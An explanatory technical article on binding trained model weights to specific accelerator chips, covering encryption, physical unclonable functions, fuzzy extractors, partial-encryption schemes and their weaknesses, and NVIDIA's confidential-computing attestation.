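# Binding Trained Model Weights to Specific Accelerator Chips

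## What does it mean to bind a model's weights to a chip?

Binding a model's weights to a chip means making a trained neural network work on authorised chips and fail, or work badly, on all others. Ordinarily, the weights are a file of numbers, and anyone with a copy can run the model on any machine with enough memory and the right software. Engineers have proposed several ways to restrict this, which differ in what they tie the weights to and whom they stop.

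A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next units. Most units also add a constant, the bias, to the sum, and it counts here as a weight. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network's outputs fit its training data. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the non-profit research organisation RAND, describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Eight billion weights at 16 bits each take up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

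An accelerator is a chip built for this arithmetic, with circuits that carry out thousands of multiplications at once. Graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the familiar examples. Weights move freely between such chips partly by convention. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical version of this convention, in which a processor's instruction set is a contract and software runs correctly on any chip that implements it, whatever its internal circuits. Accelerators differ from one another more than ordinary processors do, but software libraries translate a network into each chip's instructions, and the weights are numbers in widely shared formats.

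No two transistors are exactly alike, but digital circuits suppress the differences. Suppose a circuit treats anything below 0.3 volts as a 0 and anything above 0.5 volts as a 1. If one chip outputs 0.68 volts and another outputs 0.72, both have produced a 1. The next stage restores the signal, so the deviations don't accumulate. Two fault-free chips of the same design that perform the same operations in the same order therefore produce the same bits, and training leaves no mark of the individual chip in the weights file.

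*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) provides the nearest measured evidence. It uses the rounding errors from a sequence of network layers as a fingerprint. GPUs of the same model produced the same fingerprint as long as they ran the same software version, while different GPU models produced different ones. Rounding errors can therefore reveal a chip's type, but apparently not which individual chip it is.

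### Why developers want binding

The most obvious reason to bind weights to a chip is to protect them from theft. Weights represent billions of dollars of training investment and could do serious harm in the wrong hands, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on interviews with people in industry, government and civil society. (Some of its authors disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security.) A thief can profit from a model without understanding it. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in GPU memory, points out that a competitor can reuse stolen weights, train them further or sell access to them at negligible extra cost. It also notes that a model in service is very exposed because its developer has to spread it across rented accelerators and shared data centres.

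Weights are in some ways easier to protect because they come as a file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which a company can keep on a few secured servers, with research know-how, which leaks through conversations and documents. But a thief who copies the file once has all the weights. Binding is meant to protect them after that happens.

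Licensing is different because the developer hands the file over on purpose. *Tessera* (2026), a paper on weights in edge devices (machines that run a model where it is needed, such as cars and medical instruments), reports that manufacturers increasingly license models per device or per use. Dorfmeister, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2026), in *A PUF-Based Approach for Copy Protection of Intellectual Property*, focus on factory machinery. A pirate cloning an industrial robot must do the hard work of reverse-engineering the hardware, but can then simply copy the software and the neural network. Larger models raise the same problem when a customer insists on running them on its own servers, for instance because its data is not allowed to leave the building. Gekker and colleagues see protected hardware as a way for a developer to serve such customers and still keep control of the weights.

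Finally, a developer or a regulator may care where a model runs even if nobody is stealing it. Clifford and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic model locked to a particular MRI scanner, so that hospitals use it only with the calibrated machine it was meant for. They also acknowledge that people without access to the authorised hardware lose access to the model.

Binding aims to prevent the use of a stolen model, while watermarking, an older response to copying, helps the owner identify one. A watermark is a hidden, identifiable pattern in a model, such as a message embedded in the weights or an unusual answer to certain secret inputs. If the owner later finds a suspicious model, the pattern is evidence of where it came from. *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (2025) makes a similar distinction between a stain, which identifies a stolen copy, and a lock,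 which makes the model unusable without a secret trigger. *Authority Backdoor* (2025) argues that proof of ownership comes after the fact and cannot prevent anyone from using the stolen model. A watermark also helps little against a thief who runs the model in private, where the owner has no occasion to test it. But binding offers no evidence of ownership if it fails, so a developer could reasonably want both.

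### Three routes

The first route is to encrypt the weights under a key that only the authorised chip has. Encryption scrambles data by a public procedure that depends on a secret number, the key, and only someone with the right key can undo it. The simplest procedure is exclusive-or, written ⊕, which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. For example, if eight bits of a weight are w = 01100110 and the key is k = 11010010, the encrypted version is w ⊕ k = 10110100. Applying the same key again restores the original, since (w ⊕ k) ⊕ k = w, while applying the wrong key 01010011 gives 11100111. Dorfmeister and colleagues use this operation on selected weights. Exclusive-or encryption is perfectly secret only if the key is random, as long as the data and never reused, so for large files engineers generally use ciphers such as AES, which can encrypt any amount of data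 with one short key (at most 256 bits).

How hard a key is to guess depends on its entropy, which measures how many values it could have had. A key with b bits of entropy has 2^b equally likely values, and an attacker who tries them one by one needs half that many attempts on average. A long key can still have low entropy. If a chip's secret is one of about a million possible values, it has 20 bits of entropy. Turning it into a 256-bit key with a public formula does not make it harder to guess, because the attacker can run the same million values through the formula. A truly random 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, which is too many for anyone to search.

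The chip may keep the key in protected storage or regenerate it from tiny manufacturing differences using a physical unclonable function (PUF). In either case, the chip has to decrypt the weights before it can multiply by them, so they exist somewhere in the machine as ordinary, portable numbers. Much of the engineering in this approach concerns where the decrypted weights are held and who can read them.

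On the second route, the chip's key changes the computation, and the weights in the file are not encrypted. For example, each unit in a circuit could have one secret key bit, and a bit of 1 would flip the sign of the unit's sum. A developer who trains the network with those flips gets weights that are correct for that pattern of flips. Someone who loads the same weights into an ordinary accelerator gets the signs wrong in about half the units, and the errors compound from layer to layer. Clifford and colleagues cite a 2020 design of this general kind, the Hardware Protected Neural Network of Chakraborty and colleagues, whose training procedure depends on a key held in a trusted device.

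The secret can also be part of the input data. In *Authority Backdoor*, the network learns its task only for inputs that carry a trigger pattern, which the authorised device derives from its own hardware. This hardware dependence binds the model to the device. If the trigger were just a secret picture, anyone who stole it could use the model anywhere.

The third route uses analog hardware, which does not suppress the differences between chips as digital circuits do. Some experimental accelerators store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell in a grid, called a crossbar, and multiply by letting current flow through it. The cells have imperfections that vary from chip to chip, so a chip loaded with weights W actually multiplies by W + D, where D is that chip's fixed errors. (In real devices the errors may also depend on W, which complicates the algebra but not the idea.)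 If the developer trains the network on chip A, training finds weights W for which W + D_A works well. On chip B, the same weights act as W + D_B, which is off by D_B − D_A at every cell. The chip's flaws serve as a key that nobody chose. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton coined the term "mortal computation" for networks that, like this one, are lost when their hardware fails.

Only device variation, the lasting differences between chips, can bind a model's weights to one chip. Random fluctuation from one reading to the next can't, because it affects the authorised chip as much as any other. Binding does not strictly require analog multiplication. Dorfmeister and colleagues describe earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, who trained a network around the characteristic errors of one memory module. Dorfmeister and colleagues object that such a network must be trained separately for every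 piece of hardware, whereas encryption works on any finished model.

### One chip, a group or a type

A model's weights can be bound to a single chip, a chosen set of chips, or every chip of a certain design. Binding to a single chip is the strictest option and the most inconvenient. If the part that supplies the key breaks, the model stops working, and the owner has to encrypt an unencrypted original again for the replacement. A large model also does not fit on one accelerator.

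A group of chips is therefore the more natural unit in a data centre. The developer could load the same secret into every authorised chip, but compromising one chip would then expose the secret they all share. Key wrapping avoids this. The developer encrypts the weights once under a key K, then encrypts K separately under each chip's own key. For a thousand chips, the developer needs only one copy of the large encrypted file and a thousand short wrapped keys.

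Binding weights to a type of chip relies on a feature that all chips of that design share and others lack, such as a number format, a special instruction or the timing of an operation. This method needs no record of individual chips, and a broken chip is easy to replace with another of the same type. However, an attacker may be able to buy a chip that the lock accepts, so the lock restricts who can run the model only as far as someone restricts who can get the hardware. Clifford and colleagues describe fingerprints for device families, chip models and individual devices, and they warn that chip revisions and driver updates could lock out legitimate users.

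### Hard locks and soft locks

Clifford and colleagues also supply a definition of what it is for a lock to work. Let P(m, h) be the performance of a model m on hardware h, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0 is random guessing. (A classifier that sorts pictures into ten equally common kinds and is right a tenth of the time scores 0.) Let T(m, h) be its running time. Any lock has to leave authorised users alone. If L is the locked version of m, then on every authorised chip a

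P(L, a) ≈ P(m, a) and T(L, a) ≈ T(m, a).

The two kinds of lock differ in what happens on an unauthorised chip u. Under a soft lock the model is much worse or much slower than the original would have been there:

P(L, u) ≪ P(m, u) or T(L, u) ≫ T(m, u).

Under a hard lock it is no better than guessing:

P(L, u) ≈ 0.

The signs ≈ and ≪ have no fixed thresholds, so the border is a matter of judgement. More importantly, the definitions cover what happens when someone runs the locked file as it stands, not the effort needed to remove the lock. "Hard" refers only to the damage on other hardware, so weights encrypted under a key with 20 bits of entropy meet the definition of a hard lock, even though about a million guesses will open them.

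Dorfmeister and colleagues deliberately choose a weaker protection than a hard lock. They encrypt only some of the weights, which saves decryption time, and they conjecture that a pirate is less likely to suspect a removable protection if the copied model runs but performs poorly. A hard lock would surely be better for the hospital scanner, since a diagnostic model that is wrong without anyone noticing is more dangerous than one that plainly does not work.

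### Three attackers

Whether a binding holds depends on what the attacker has besides the bound weights. A file-only attacker has neither an authorised chip nor access to the working model, but can study the file, guess keys and run the weights on other machines. Clifford and colleagues design their locks against this attacker, who knows the architecture and every stored parameter. They don't consider attackers with physical access to the authorised hardware. Dorfmeister and colleagues make much the same assumptions, but also assume that the encryption method is public, so security depends entirely on the key.

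An attacker with query access, which any paying customer of an online service has, can also send inputs to the working model and use the outputs to train a new model that imitates it. This procedure is known as distillation. The new model has its own weights, which can run anywhere, so the attacker doesn't need to break the binding on the original weights.

An attacker who holds an authorised chip can run the model on it for as long as they like. Dorfmeister and colleagues concede that someone who can watch the program run can record each weight once it has been decrypted, and that someone who can query the chip's PUF can compute the key. *Tessera* also lists chilling memory chips so that they keep their contents after the power goes off, and inserting a probe between memory and processor to record the data passing between them. A customer who licenses a model to run on their own device has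 the same access, so commercial uses of binding on customers' devices must contend with the strongest of the three attackers.

Any of these attackers may also have training data and computing power, which they could use to repair a damaged model by training it further. How much this achieves depends on how much information can still be recovered from the bound file. If the developer has encrypted all the weights with a strong key, the file offers no advantage over training from scratch. A file with most of its weights unencrypted, or a soft-locked model that still partly works, may offer a considerable advantage. An attacker with enough data and computing power could ignore the file and train a comparable model from scratch, so the cost of doing that is the most that any binding can impose.

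## How can weights be encrypted so that only one chip can decrypt them?

Standard ciphers encrypt weights well enough. The harder problems are giving one chip a key that no other chip has and keeping the weights hidden after that chip decrypts them.

AES in counter mode is a common choice of cipher. It encrypts a running count (0, 1, 2 and so on) under the key to produce a keystream of random-looking bits, then combines the keystream with the weights by exclusive-or (⊕) to encrypt them. Combining the encrypted weights with the same keystream decrypts them. The one strict rule is never to use any part of the keystream twice, and *Tessera* includes a proof that reuse leaks information about the weights. If two blocks of weights w₁ and w₂ share the keystream s, an attacker can combine the encrypted blocks to cancel it out: (w₁ ⊕ s) ⊕ (w₂ ⊕ s) = w₁ ⊕ w₂. Some networks contain long runs of zeros,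 and wherever w₂ is zero, the attacker reads w₁ directly. *Tessera* avoids reusing keystream by deriving the count from each block's memory address.

### Where the chip's secret comes from

A manufacturer can write a key into the chip at the factory, using electronic fuses that change permanently when a current passes through them. In *Tessera*, the fuses hold the private half of an RSA key pair, which is the only key that can decrypt what anyone encrypts with the public half. The developer encrypts the weights with a random 256-bit AES key, then uses the chip's public key to encrypt that AES key and a fingerprint of the program allowed to use it. A secure processor inside the chip decrypts both, checks the program and passes the AES key to a decryption circuit over internal wires that the main processor cannot read. The developer never needs the private key, but the manufacturer might know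 it, since *Tessera* allows the manufacturer to generate the pair elsewhere and inject it. The private key also stays physically in the chip when the power is off.

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a security component that creates keys internally and uses them on request without exporting them. It also records which software the machine has started, and the owner can make a key usable only if that record matches an expected value. Bang and Lee (2025), in *On-Device DNN Model Binding with TPM-Backed Selective Layer Encryption*, bind weights this way. A TPM is part of the machine, not the accelerator, so moving the accelerator to another machine would leave the key behind. A TPM can also be software instead of a separate chip, as on the Raspberry Pi 4 in their experiment, where it runs in a protected area of the main processor.

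A chip with a PUF regenerates its key from its manufacturing differences whenever the key is needed, instead of storing it. Kietzmann, Schmidt and Wählisch (2023), in *PUF for the Commons*, built such a system for cheap microcontrollers that have no secure key storage. Without the PUF, the key would be stored in ordinary flash memory, where anyone who could connect to it could read the key. A PUF's response is slightly different every time, so the chip needs a way to correct the errors.

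### Memory cells as a fingerprint

The best-studied PUF for this purpose uses SRAM, the fast memory found on nearly every processor. An SRAM cell has two small inverting circuits that feed each other, which makes it stable in either of two states. When the power comes on, the cell settles into one of them. The two circuits are never perfectly equal, and in most cells the imbalance is large enough to produce the same state nearly every time. *SRAM-Based PUF Reliability Prediction Using Cell-Imbalance Characterization in the State Space Diagram* (2024) reports how often individual cells started as 1 over many restarts. Most had a clear tendency toward 1 or 0. The remaining cells, which varied between restarts, were the PUF's main weakness.

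Engineers compare two fingerprints by their Hamming distance, the share of positions at which they differ. For example, 10110010 and 10010011 differ in two of eight positions, so their distance is 0.25. The distance should be near 0 for two readings of the same chip and near 0.5 for readings of different chips, about what two series of coin tosses would give.

Kietzmann and colleagues measured 708 microcontrollers of one type, each with 64 kilobytes of SRAM, that had been running experiments in a public test facility for years. On average, 48% of cells differed between chips and 6% differed between readings of the same chip. In a block of 8,192 cells, a second reading of the right chip therefore differs in about 490 cells, and a reading of the wrong chip differs in about 3,900. This gap is large enough to recognise a chip, but a decryption key has to be exactly right, because one wrong bit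 in an AES key turns the decrypted weights into noise.

### Turning a noisy reading into an exact key

A fuzzy extractor solves this problem with an error-correcting code. The simplest code repeats each bit, so a key bit of 1 becomes 11111 and a 0 becomes 00000. The method has two phases.

Enrolment happens once, in a place the developer trusts. Suppose five cells of the chip read 10110 and the randomly chosen key bit is 1, which is encoded as the codeword 11111. The exclusive-or of the reading and the codeword is 01001. This is the helper data, and it is stored in unprotected memory. If the cells are unbiased, an attacker learns nothing about the key bit from the helper data, because both codewords are equally likely to have produced it. *Timing Attack Resilient Decoding Algorithms for Physical Unclonable Functions* (2016) gives this as the reason the helper data can be public.

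The chip reconstructs the key whenever it needs it. The cells now read 10010, with one error. Combining this reading with the helper data gives 11011. Most of these bits are 1, so the chip recovers the key bit 1. A different chip whose cells read 01100 gets 00101 and recovers a 0. Over a whole key, a wrong chip gets about half the bits wrong. In practice, the chip often uses the corrected bits to restore the original reading, then puts the reading through a hash function, a one-way formula that compresses it to the right length.

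More repetition makes the key more reliable. Suppose that each cell is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, and that each key bit is spread over 15 cells. The majority is wrong only if at least eight of the 15 are:

P(bit wrong) = Σ C(15, i) · 0.05^i · 0.95^(15−i), summed from i = 8 to 15, ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻⁷.

Each bit of the key uses 15 cells and fails about 2 times in 10 million attempts. A 256-bit key therefore takes 3,840 cells and fails about once in 20,000 attempts. When it fails, the chip can restart and read the cells again.

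These figures depend heavily on the error rate. The same key would fail about once in 350 attempts at a bit error rate of 8.6%, the worst that Kietzmann and colleagues found. They also cite measurements in which temperatures of −40 and +80 °C raised the distance between readings of one chip from 0.06 to 0.1.

As a cell ages, the switching voltages of its transistors drift, which shifts its balance. *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers* (2020) describes a test in which 16 Arduino boards switched on and off for two years under normal conditions. The number of bits that differed from the original reading rose by 19.3%, less than accelerated tests in hot, high-voltage conditions had suggested. That increase would raise the 5% in the example to about 6%, and the key would fail about once in 5,000 attempts, which is tolerable if the designer allows for it from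 the start.

### How biased cells leak the key

Adding cells can improve reliability but doesn't always ensure secrecy. The helper data is harmless only if an attacker cannot predict the cells' values. Chips of one design share a layout, and *Efficient Bound for Conditional Min-Entropy of Physical Unclonable Functions Beyond IID* (2020) lists careless layout, neighbouring circuits and small deviations in the production masks as causes of bias. In the 708 microcontrollers, the more common value at a typical cell position occurred on about 60% of the chips.

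Suppose a group has 15 cells, each of which starts as 1 on 60% of chips. The helper data equals the cells' values if the key bit is 0, so it usually contains more 1s than 0s, and it equals the inverted values if the key bit is 1, so it usually contains more 0s. An attacker who counts the 1s in the helper data can therefore guess the key bit correctly about 79% of the time. For a 256-bit key, this raises the chance of guessing the whole key on the first try from 2⁻²⁵⁶ to about 2⁻⁸⁸. The attack still works if some positions lean towards 0 and others towards 1, as long as the attacker has measured enough chips of the same type to know which are which.

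Longer groups make the key more reliable, but they also make the count more informative, which reveals more about the key. *Building Secure SRAM PUF Key Generators on Resource Constrained Devices* (2019) gives the usual worst-case rule that if a code spreads k secret bits over n cells, the helper data may reveal up to n − k bits. With 15-fold repetition, that is up to 14 bits per group, but 15 cells with this bias contain only about 11 bits of entropy. Because the possible leak exceeds the entropy, the rule guarantees no secrecy, although the direct calculation shows that some remains.

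Kietzmann and colleagues calculated the entropy loss for their own chips. They combined repetition with a more efficient code and began with 192 random bits. Without repetition, the key kept 182 bits of entropy, but reconstruction failed too often to be useful. With 13 repetitions, only 82 bits were left. They settled on five, which left a comfortable 144 bits and produced no uncorrected errors in their measurements. Reconstruction took 10 to 20 milliseconds on these inexpensive chips.

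Other attacks target the PUF itself. Some PUFs accept many inputs, called challenges, and give a different response to each. An attacker who records enough of these pairs can train a model to predict the rest. Start-up SRAM is much less exposed to this attack because it has only one response, so there is no pattern of inputs and outputs to learn. It isn't strictly unclonable, though. Kietzmann and colleagues mention researchers who used a focused ion beam, a laboratory instrument for altering chips, to copy the SRAM fingerprint of a common device. *Building Secure SRAM PUF Key Generators on Resource Constrained Devices* warns that, depending on the error-correcting code, an attacker who can alter the helper data may learn more about the key than one who only reads it.

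### Which chips already have a usable PUF?

A developer cannot add a circuit to a chip that is already in a customer's machine, so PUFs that need only software have attracted considerable interest. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) surveys 37 of them for model protection. Apart from SRAM start-up, most work by pushing a component until it makes errors. Software can stop refreshing DRAM (the larger main memory) until cells lose their charge, read it too quickly, or access one row so often that bits flip in the next (rowhammer). It can also run a circuit too fast or at too low a voltage.

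| Source of the response | Response time | Readable while the system runs? |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM at start-up | milliseconds to seconds | normally no |
| SRAM errors at low voltage | about 125 ms | yes |
| DRAM at start-up | minutes | no |
| DRAM without refresh | about 1–6 minutes | in some designs |
| DRAM rowhammer | about 1–2 minutes | yes |
| DRAM read too quickly | about 3–90 ms | yes |
| Flash, repeated writing | minutes | yes |
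| Timing errors in processors and other circuits | microseconds | yes for the GPU design; mostly not reported |
| Motion sensors | seconds | yes |

Li and Merchant think the most practical memory-based PUF for use at run time is one that reads DRAM faster than its rated speed, provided the machine lets software change the memory's timing. They also want the PUF to respond in about the time one inference takes, which seems stricter than necessary. If the chip can store the resulting key safely, it needs the PUF only when it loads the model, and a start-up SRAM PUF is fast enough for that.

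Only one of the 37 designs, from 2020, uses a GPU. It overclocks the chip during matrix multiplication and uses the resulting errors as the fingerprint. Responses differed by 55.6% between chips and by 9.9% between readings of one chip. That gap is large enough to tell chips apart, but with a 9.9% error rate the 256-bit key from the earlier example would fail about once in 120 attempts, so it would need a stronger error-correcting code. The operator would also have to run the accelerator outside its specified limits whenever it needs the key, and few data centres would want to do that. Van Aubel and colleagues published PUF measurements on GPUs in 2015, but they used an older generation of chips, so their results are weak evidence about current ones.

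The evidence for built-in PUFs is better for programmable chips. Frank, Schmid and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Data-Binding in FPGA-based Hardware Architectures utilizing PUFs*, note that the Zynq UltraScale+, which combines processors with reconfigurable logic, includes a PUF for encrypting user data in external memory, and that users cannot read this PUF directly. Their own design instead uses a PUF in the memory module that stores the data, combined with a second key from the user, so a thief who has the module still lacks the user's key. Each read or write took 0.58 microseconds on an older Zynq chip. If one access handles eight bytes, a 16-gigabyte model would take almost 20 minutes to load, so the design suits small confidential records better than large models.

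Of the 37 works, Li and Merchant name only four that quantify the entropy left after error correction or the information that the helper data reveals, one of them by Kietzmann and colleagues. For most of the others, nobody knows whether the key has 200 bits of entropy or 20. Li and Merchant also find that software PUFs are operated by ordinary system software, so an attacker who controls the operating system may be able to query the PUF repeatedly, record its responses or alter the helper data. Software PUFs can thus stop an attacker who has only the files, but can hardly stop one who has the chip and administrator rights on it.

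### Three schemes for encrypting weights

*Device-Bind Key-Storageless Hardware AI Model IP Protection* (Pan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) describes a complete system for selling models device by device. Its PUF sends signals through a chain of small circuits. Slight differences in delay produce a brief pulse, and the output is 1 if the pulse is strong and long enough. When a customer registers a device, the developer sends it a series of challenges and stores the responses. Later, when the device requests a model, the developer picks one of the stored responses as the key, the developer and the device prove to each other that they know it, and the developer sends the encrypted weights. The developer's list of responses therefore becomes a target for theft.

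Pan and colleagues encrypt the weights with a method adapted from image encryption rather than with AES. The method shuffles the weights of each layer and then changes their values. The shuffle comes from the logistic map, s → λs(1 − s), which behaves chaotically for suitable λ. The chip runs the map once for each weight, sorts the results and reorders the weights in the same way. It then adds a second chaotic sequence to the weights or subtracts it from them, and repeats this for several rounds. The key sets the starting values and parameters of both sequences. The layers stay encrypted in external memory, and the chip decrypts them one at a time as it needs them.

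This method was chosen because it should be faster than AES, but the experiments measure accuracy, not speed. The key also appears to be weak. In the published formulas, each of the five starting values and parameters depends on the exclusive-or of a group of key bits, which is a single bit, so there would be only 32 combinations. The intended operation may be ordinary addition, which would fit the stated ranges better. Even then, a 256-bit key would give at most about 300 million combinations, or 28 bits of entropy, and an attacker could try them all to see which one makes the network work. Unless the notation has another meaning, AES would be the safer choice.

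In a paper that first appeared in 2024, Dorfmeister and colleagues encrypt randomly chosen weights from one layer. They send the physical unclonable function (PUF) a new challenge for each weight and use the response as its key. They tested four small networks that recognise digits, clothing, spoken commands and the sentiment of film reviews, encrypting between 5% and 40% of one layer's weights. Without decryption, accuracy fell markedly at 5%. The sentiment model did no better than guessing at 10–20%, and the researchers consider about 20% sufficient in general. Decrypting on the wrong machine effectively encrypts the weights a second time and can lower accuracy further.

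These experiments used a simulated PUF, which restored every weight perfectly on the right machine. A real PUF would make errors, and with 5% bit errors and no correction, fewer than one in five 32-bit weights would come out intact. The design also scales badly because it stores the position and challenge of every encrypted weight, at 12 bytes each. The paper gives a total of 2.3 megabytes for about 20,000 weights, ten times what 12 bytes each would come to, so one of the figures is presumably wrong. Encrypting 20% of a model with 8 billion weights would require 19 gigabytes of such data, more than the model itself. It makes more sense to query the PUF once and use the result to unwrap a single AES key.

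Bang and Lee do something similar with a TPM. They encrypt a few important layers, usually the final classifier and a block near it, under an AES key that belongs to the device's TPM, and remove the unencrypted originals from the model file. Their version of AES also detects a wrong key, so the model fails to load on another device instead of giving poor answers. With two encrypted layers of ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, the first run took 127 milliseconds instead of 100, and later runs took 100. This is the simplest of the three schemes and the easiest to deploy, but it shares the weakness of any scheme that leaves most of the weights readable.

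### Is it enough to encrypt some of the layers?

Encrypting one layer is often enough to protect a model from an attacker who only copies the file and runs it. Pan and colleagues tested this on a small image network that classified handwritten digits with 99.3% accuracy. Encrypting just the last layer, which contains 1,290 numbers, reduced accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing. Encrypting just the first layer reduced it to 32%.

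An attacker who has some of the training data can recover most of the accuracy lost to encryption. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned the network with the encrypted last layer on 600 images, 1% of the original training data, and accuracy rose to 81%. With 10% of the data, it reached 96%. When they encrypted only the first layer, 600 images were enough to reach 94%.

With all layers encrypted, further training on 10% of the data still brought the network to 96% accuracy. This doesn't mean that the encryption leaked, because handwritten digits are easy to classify and a new network might do as well when trained on the same 6,000 images. Pan and colleagues don't report that comparison. Their results for a larger network, VGG-16, are more informative. Its original accuracy on a set of small colour photographs was 93.6%. After further training on 1% of the data, it recovered to 30% with one layer encrypted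 and to 15% with all layers encrypted.

Even these numbers probably overstate the strength of the defence, because Pan and colleagues' attacker starts training from the scrambled values, which are a poor starting point. A more careful attacker would replace the encrypted layers with fresh random weights and train those first. Encrypting the final classifier, as Bang and Lee do, looks particularly weak against this attack, because replacing a network's last layer and training a new one is a routine way of adapting it to a new task.

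The layers of a public model may be an even better substitute for the missing ones. Many commercial models are adapted from public models, so their layers resemble the corresponding public layers. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) assumes an attacker who combines the public model, whatever weights the device exposes and at most 1% of the task data. The attacker needs only a model that performs about as well as the protected one, not its exact weights.

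Dorfmeister and colleagues had hoped that encrypting only part of a network would keep attackers from noticing the protection. But *Hardware-Dependent Encryption for AI Models* (2024), a later paper from their institute, SCCH, calls further training of partly encrypted networks a "major threat". *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) is similarly critical of a related shortcut, which runs only the most sensitive layers inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that the machine's operator should not be able to read.

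A scrambled model that still partly works can also help an attacker find the key. *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (2025) examines a digit classifier whose owner scrambles its single-bit weights with a 256-bit PUF key. Without the key, accuracy falls from 96% to 53%, which is still far better than guessing among ten digits. If each key bit affects its own part of such a network, an attacker can change one bit at a time and keep the changes that raise accuracy. That could take hundreds of attempts instead of 2²⁵⁶. AES prevents this kind of search because a nearly correct key works no better than a random one.

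Encrypting only some of the weights saves time, and newer designs still aim for such savings. *LoREnc* (2026), for example, withholds a small component of each weight matrix that can be written as the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and a typical setting of the method, that component takes up about 0.2% of the space. But ordinary encryption is already fast. *Tessera* reports that an Intel laptop processor generates enough AES keystream for 64 bytes in 4.2 nanoseconds, and that a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and vehicles, takes 16.8 nanoseconds. At those rates, generating the keystream for a 16-gigabyte model takes about one second on the laptop and four on the Jetson. A developer who loads a model once and runs it for hours therefore has little reason to leave any of it unencrypted.

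### What happens after decryption

Full encryption protects a stored or copied file, but not the decrypted weights. In Dorfmeister and colleagues' prototype, the whole decrypted model stays in main memory while it runs. Bang and Lee erase the temporary buffer after each layer, but the decrypted layers evidently stay in memory too, since later runs take no extra time. They concede that an attacker with administrator rights can read the decrypted layers.

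*Tessera* shows that extracting a model's weights can be easy. On the Jetson, whose processor and accelerator share one memory, an attack with administrator rights recovered every byte of three networks without exploiting a software flaw. Such an attack works whether the key came from fuses, a TPM or a PUF.

As a remedy, Dorfmeister and colleagues suggest decrypting each weight just before use and encrypting it again afterwards, but this would be slow in software. *Tessera* puts the decryption circuit between the shared memory and the accelerator, so that decrypted weights exist only in the accelerator's internal memory. The circuit prepares the keystream while it waits for the encrypted weights to arrive, and the projected loss of memory speed is 1.6%. However, nobody has built the chip, and the projection is an idealised upper limit on speed that leaves out some real memory delays. The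 design also depends on correct firmware to keep the main processor out of the internal memory, and *Tessera* does not claim to protect against attackers who open the chip, disturb its power supply or measure its emissions. Data-centre accelerators address the same problem with confidential computing, which isolates a running program's memory from the machine's operator.

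## Do the accelerators in today's data centres bind weights?

NVIDIA's current data-centre GPUs can bind weights, but normally to a policy rather than a particular chip. Any genuine GPU can run the model if it and its host machine run approved software. This relies on confidential computing. NVIDIA's Hopper generation was the first to offer it commercially on GPUs, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a security study by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University.

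So far, the GPU has needed an Intel or AMD processor that can run a confidential virtual machine, a TEE that simulates a complete computer. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory to prevent attacks like *Tessera*'s on the Jetson, in which an administrator copied the decrypted weights.

### From the chip's key to the decrypted weights

NVIDIA burns a unique secret, the device identity key, into each GPU's fuses at the factory. Only a security processor inside the GPU can use the key, and it signs messages with the key to prove that they came from that GPU. NVIDIA also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine GPU.

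When the GPU starts, it accepts only firmware (the chip's built-in software) signed by NVIDIA. It then combines the fused secret with hashes of that firmware to derive a second signing key, the attestation key. Different firmware would produce a different attestation key.

Next, the GPU and its driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, use the Diffie–Hellman method to agree on a shared secret over a connection that the operator can watch. Suppose both sides openly agree on the numbers 2 and 11. The driver picks the secret number 3 and sends 2³ mod 11 = 8, where "mod 11" means the remainder after dividing by 11. The GPU picks 4 and sends 2⁴ mod 11 = 5. The driver then computes 5³ mod 11 = 4, and the GPU computes 8⁴ mod 11 = 4. Both now have the number 4, while an eavesdropper has seen only 2, 11, 8 and 5. Real systems use enormously larger numbers, because anyone could find secrets this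 small by trial. On an H100, the two sides derive 44 keys from the shared secret, for different channels and directions of traffic.

The exchange doesn't prove who is at the other end, so the driver might have agreed on a secret with an impostor. Attestation rules this out. A program called the verifier fetches the GPU's certificates and checks that each one's key signed the next, starting from its own trusted copy of NVIDIA's root certificate. It also checks with an NVIDIA service that none has been revoked. Then it requests a report, signed with the attestation key, containing up to 64 hashes of the GPU's firmware and settings, and compares the hashes with the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each version.

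NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes an arrangement in which a remote service checks the GPU's report and similar evidence from the CPU. If everything matches, the developer sends the key to the weights to the virtual machine, which can then decrypt them inside its protected memory.

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the virtual machine encrypts the weights again under one of the session keys and puts them in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The GPU fetches them from there and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory. It then computes with the decrypted weights at its normal speed. The session keys disappear when the operator shuts down the virtual machine or resets the GPU (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*).

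Gu and colleagues tested how well an H100 blocks access by its operator. They read all 4.2 million positions in the address range through which a host normally inspects and controls the GPU. With confidential computing switched on, 99.78% of them returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. NVIDIA has published no specification that would show whether these values are harmless.

They also examined six kinds of traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU. The contents of the driver's commands were encrypted, but some of the bookkeeping data around them was not, so a malicious operator could track the commands and perhaps reorder or repeat them. None of the leaks in their summary exposes weights. However, they could not assess the traffic of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, because its main components are closed-source. Most weights probably reach the GPU through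 CUDA.

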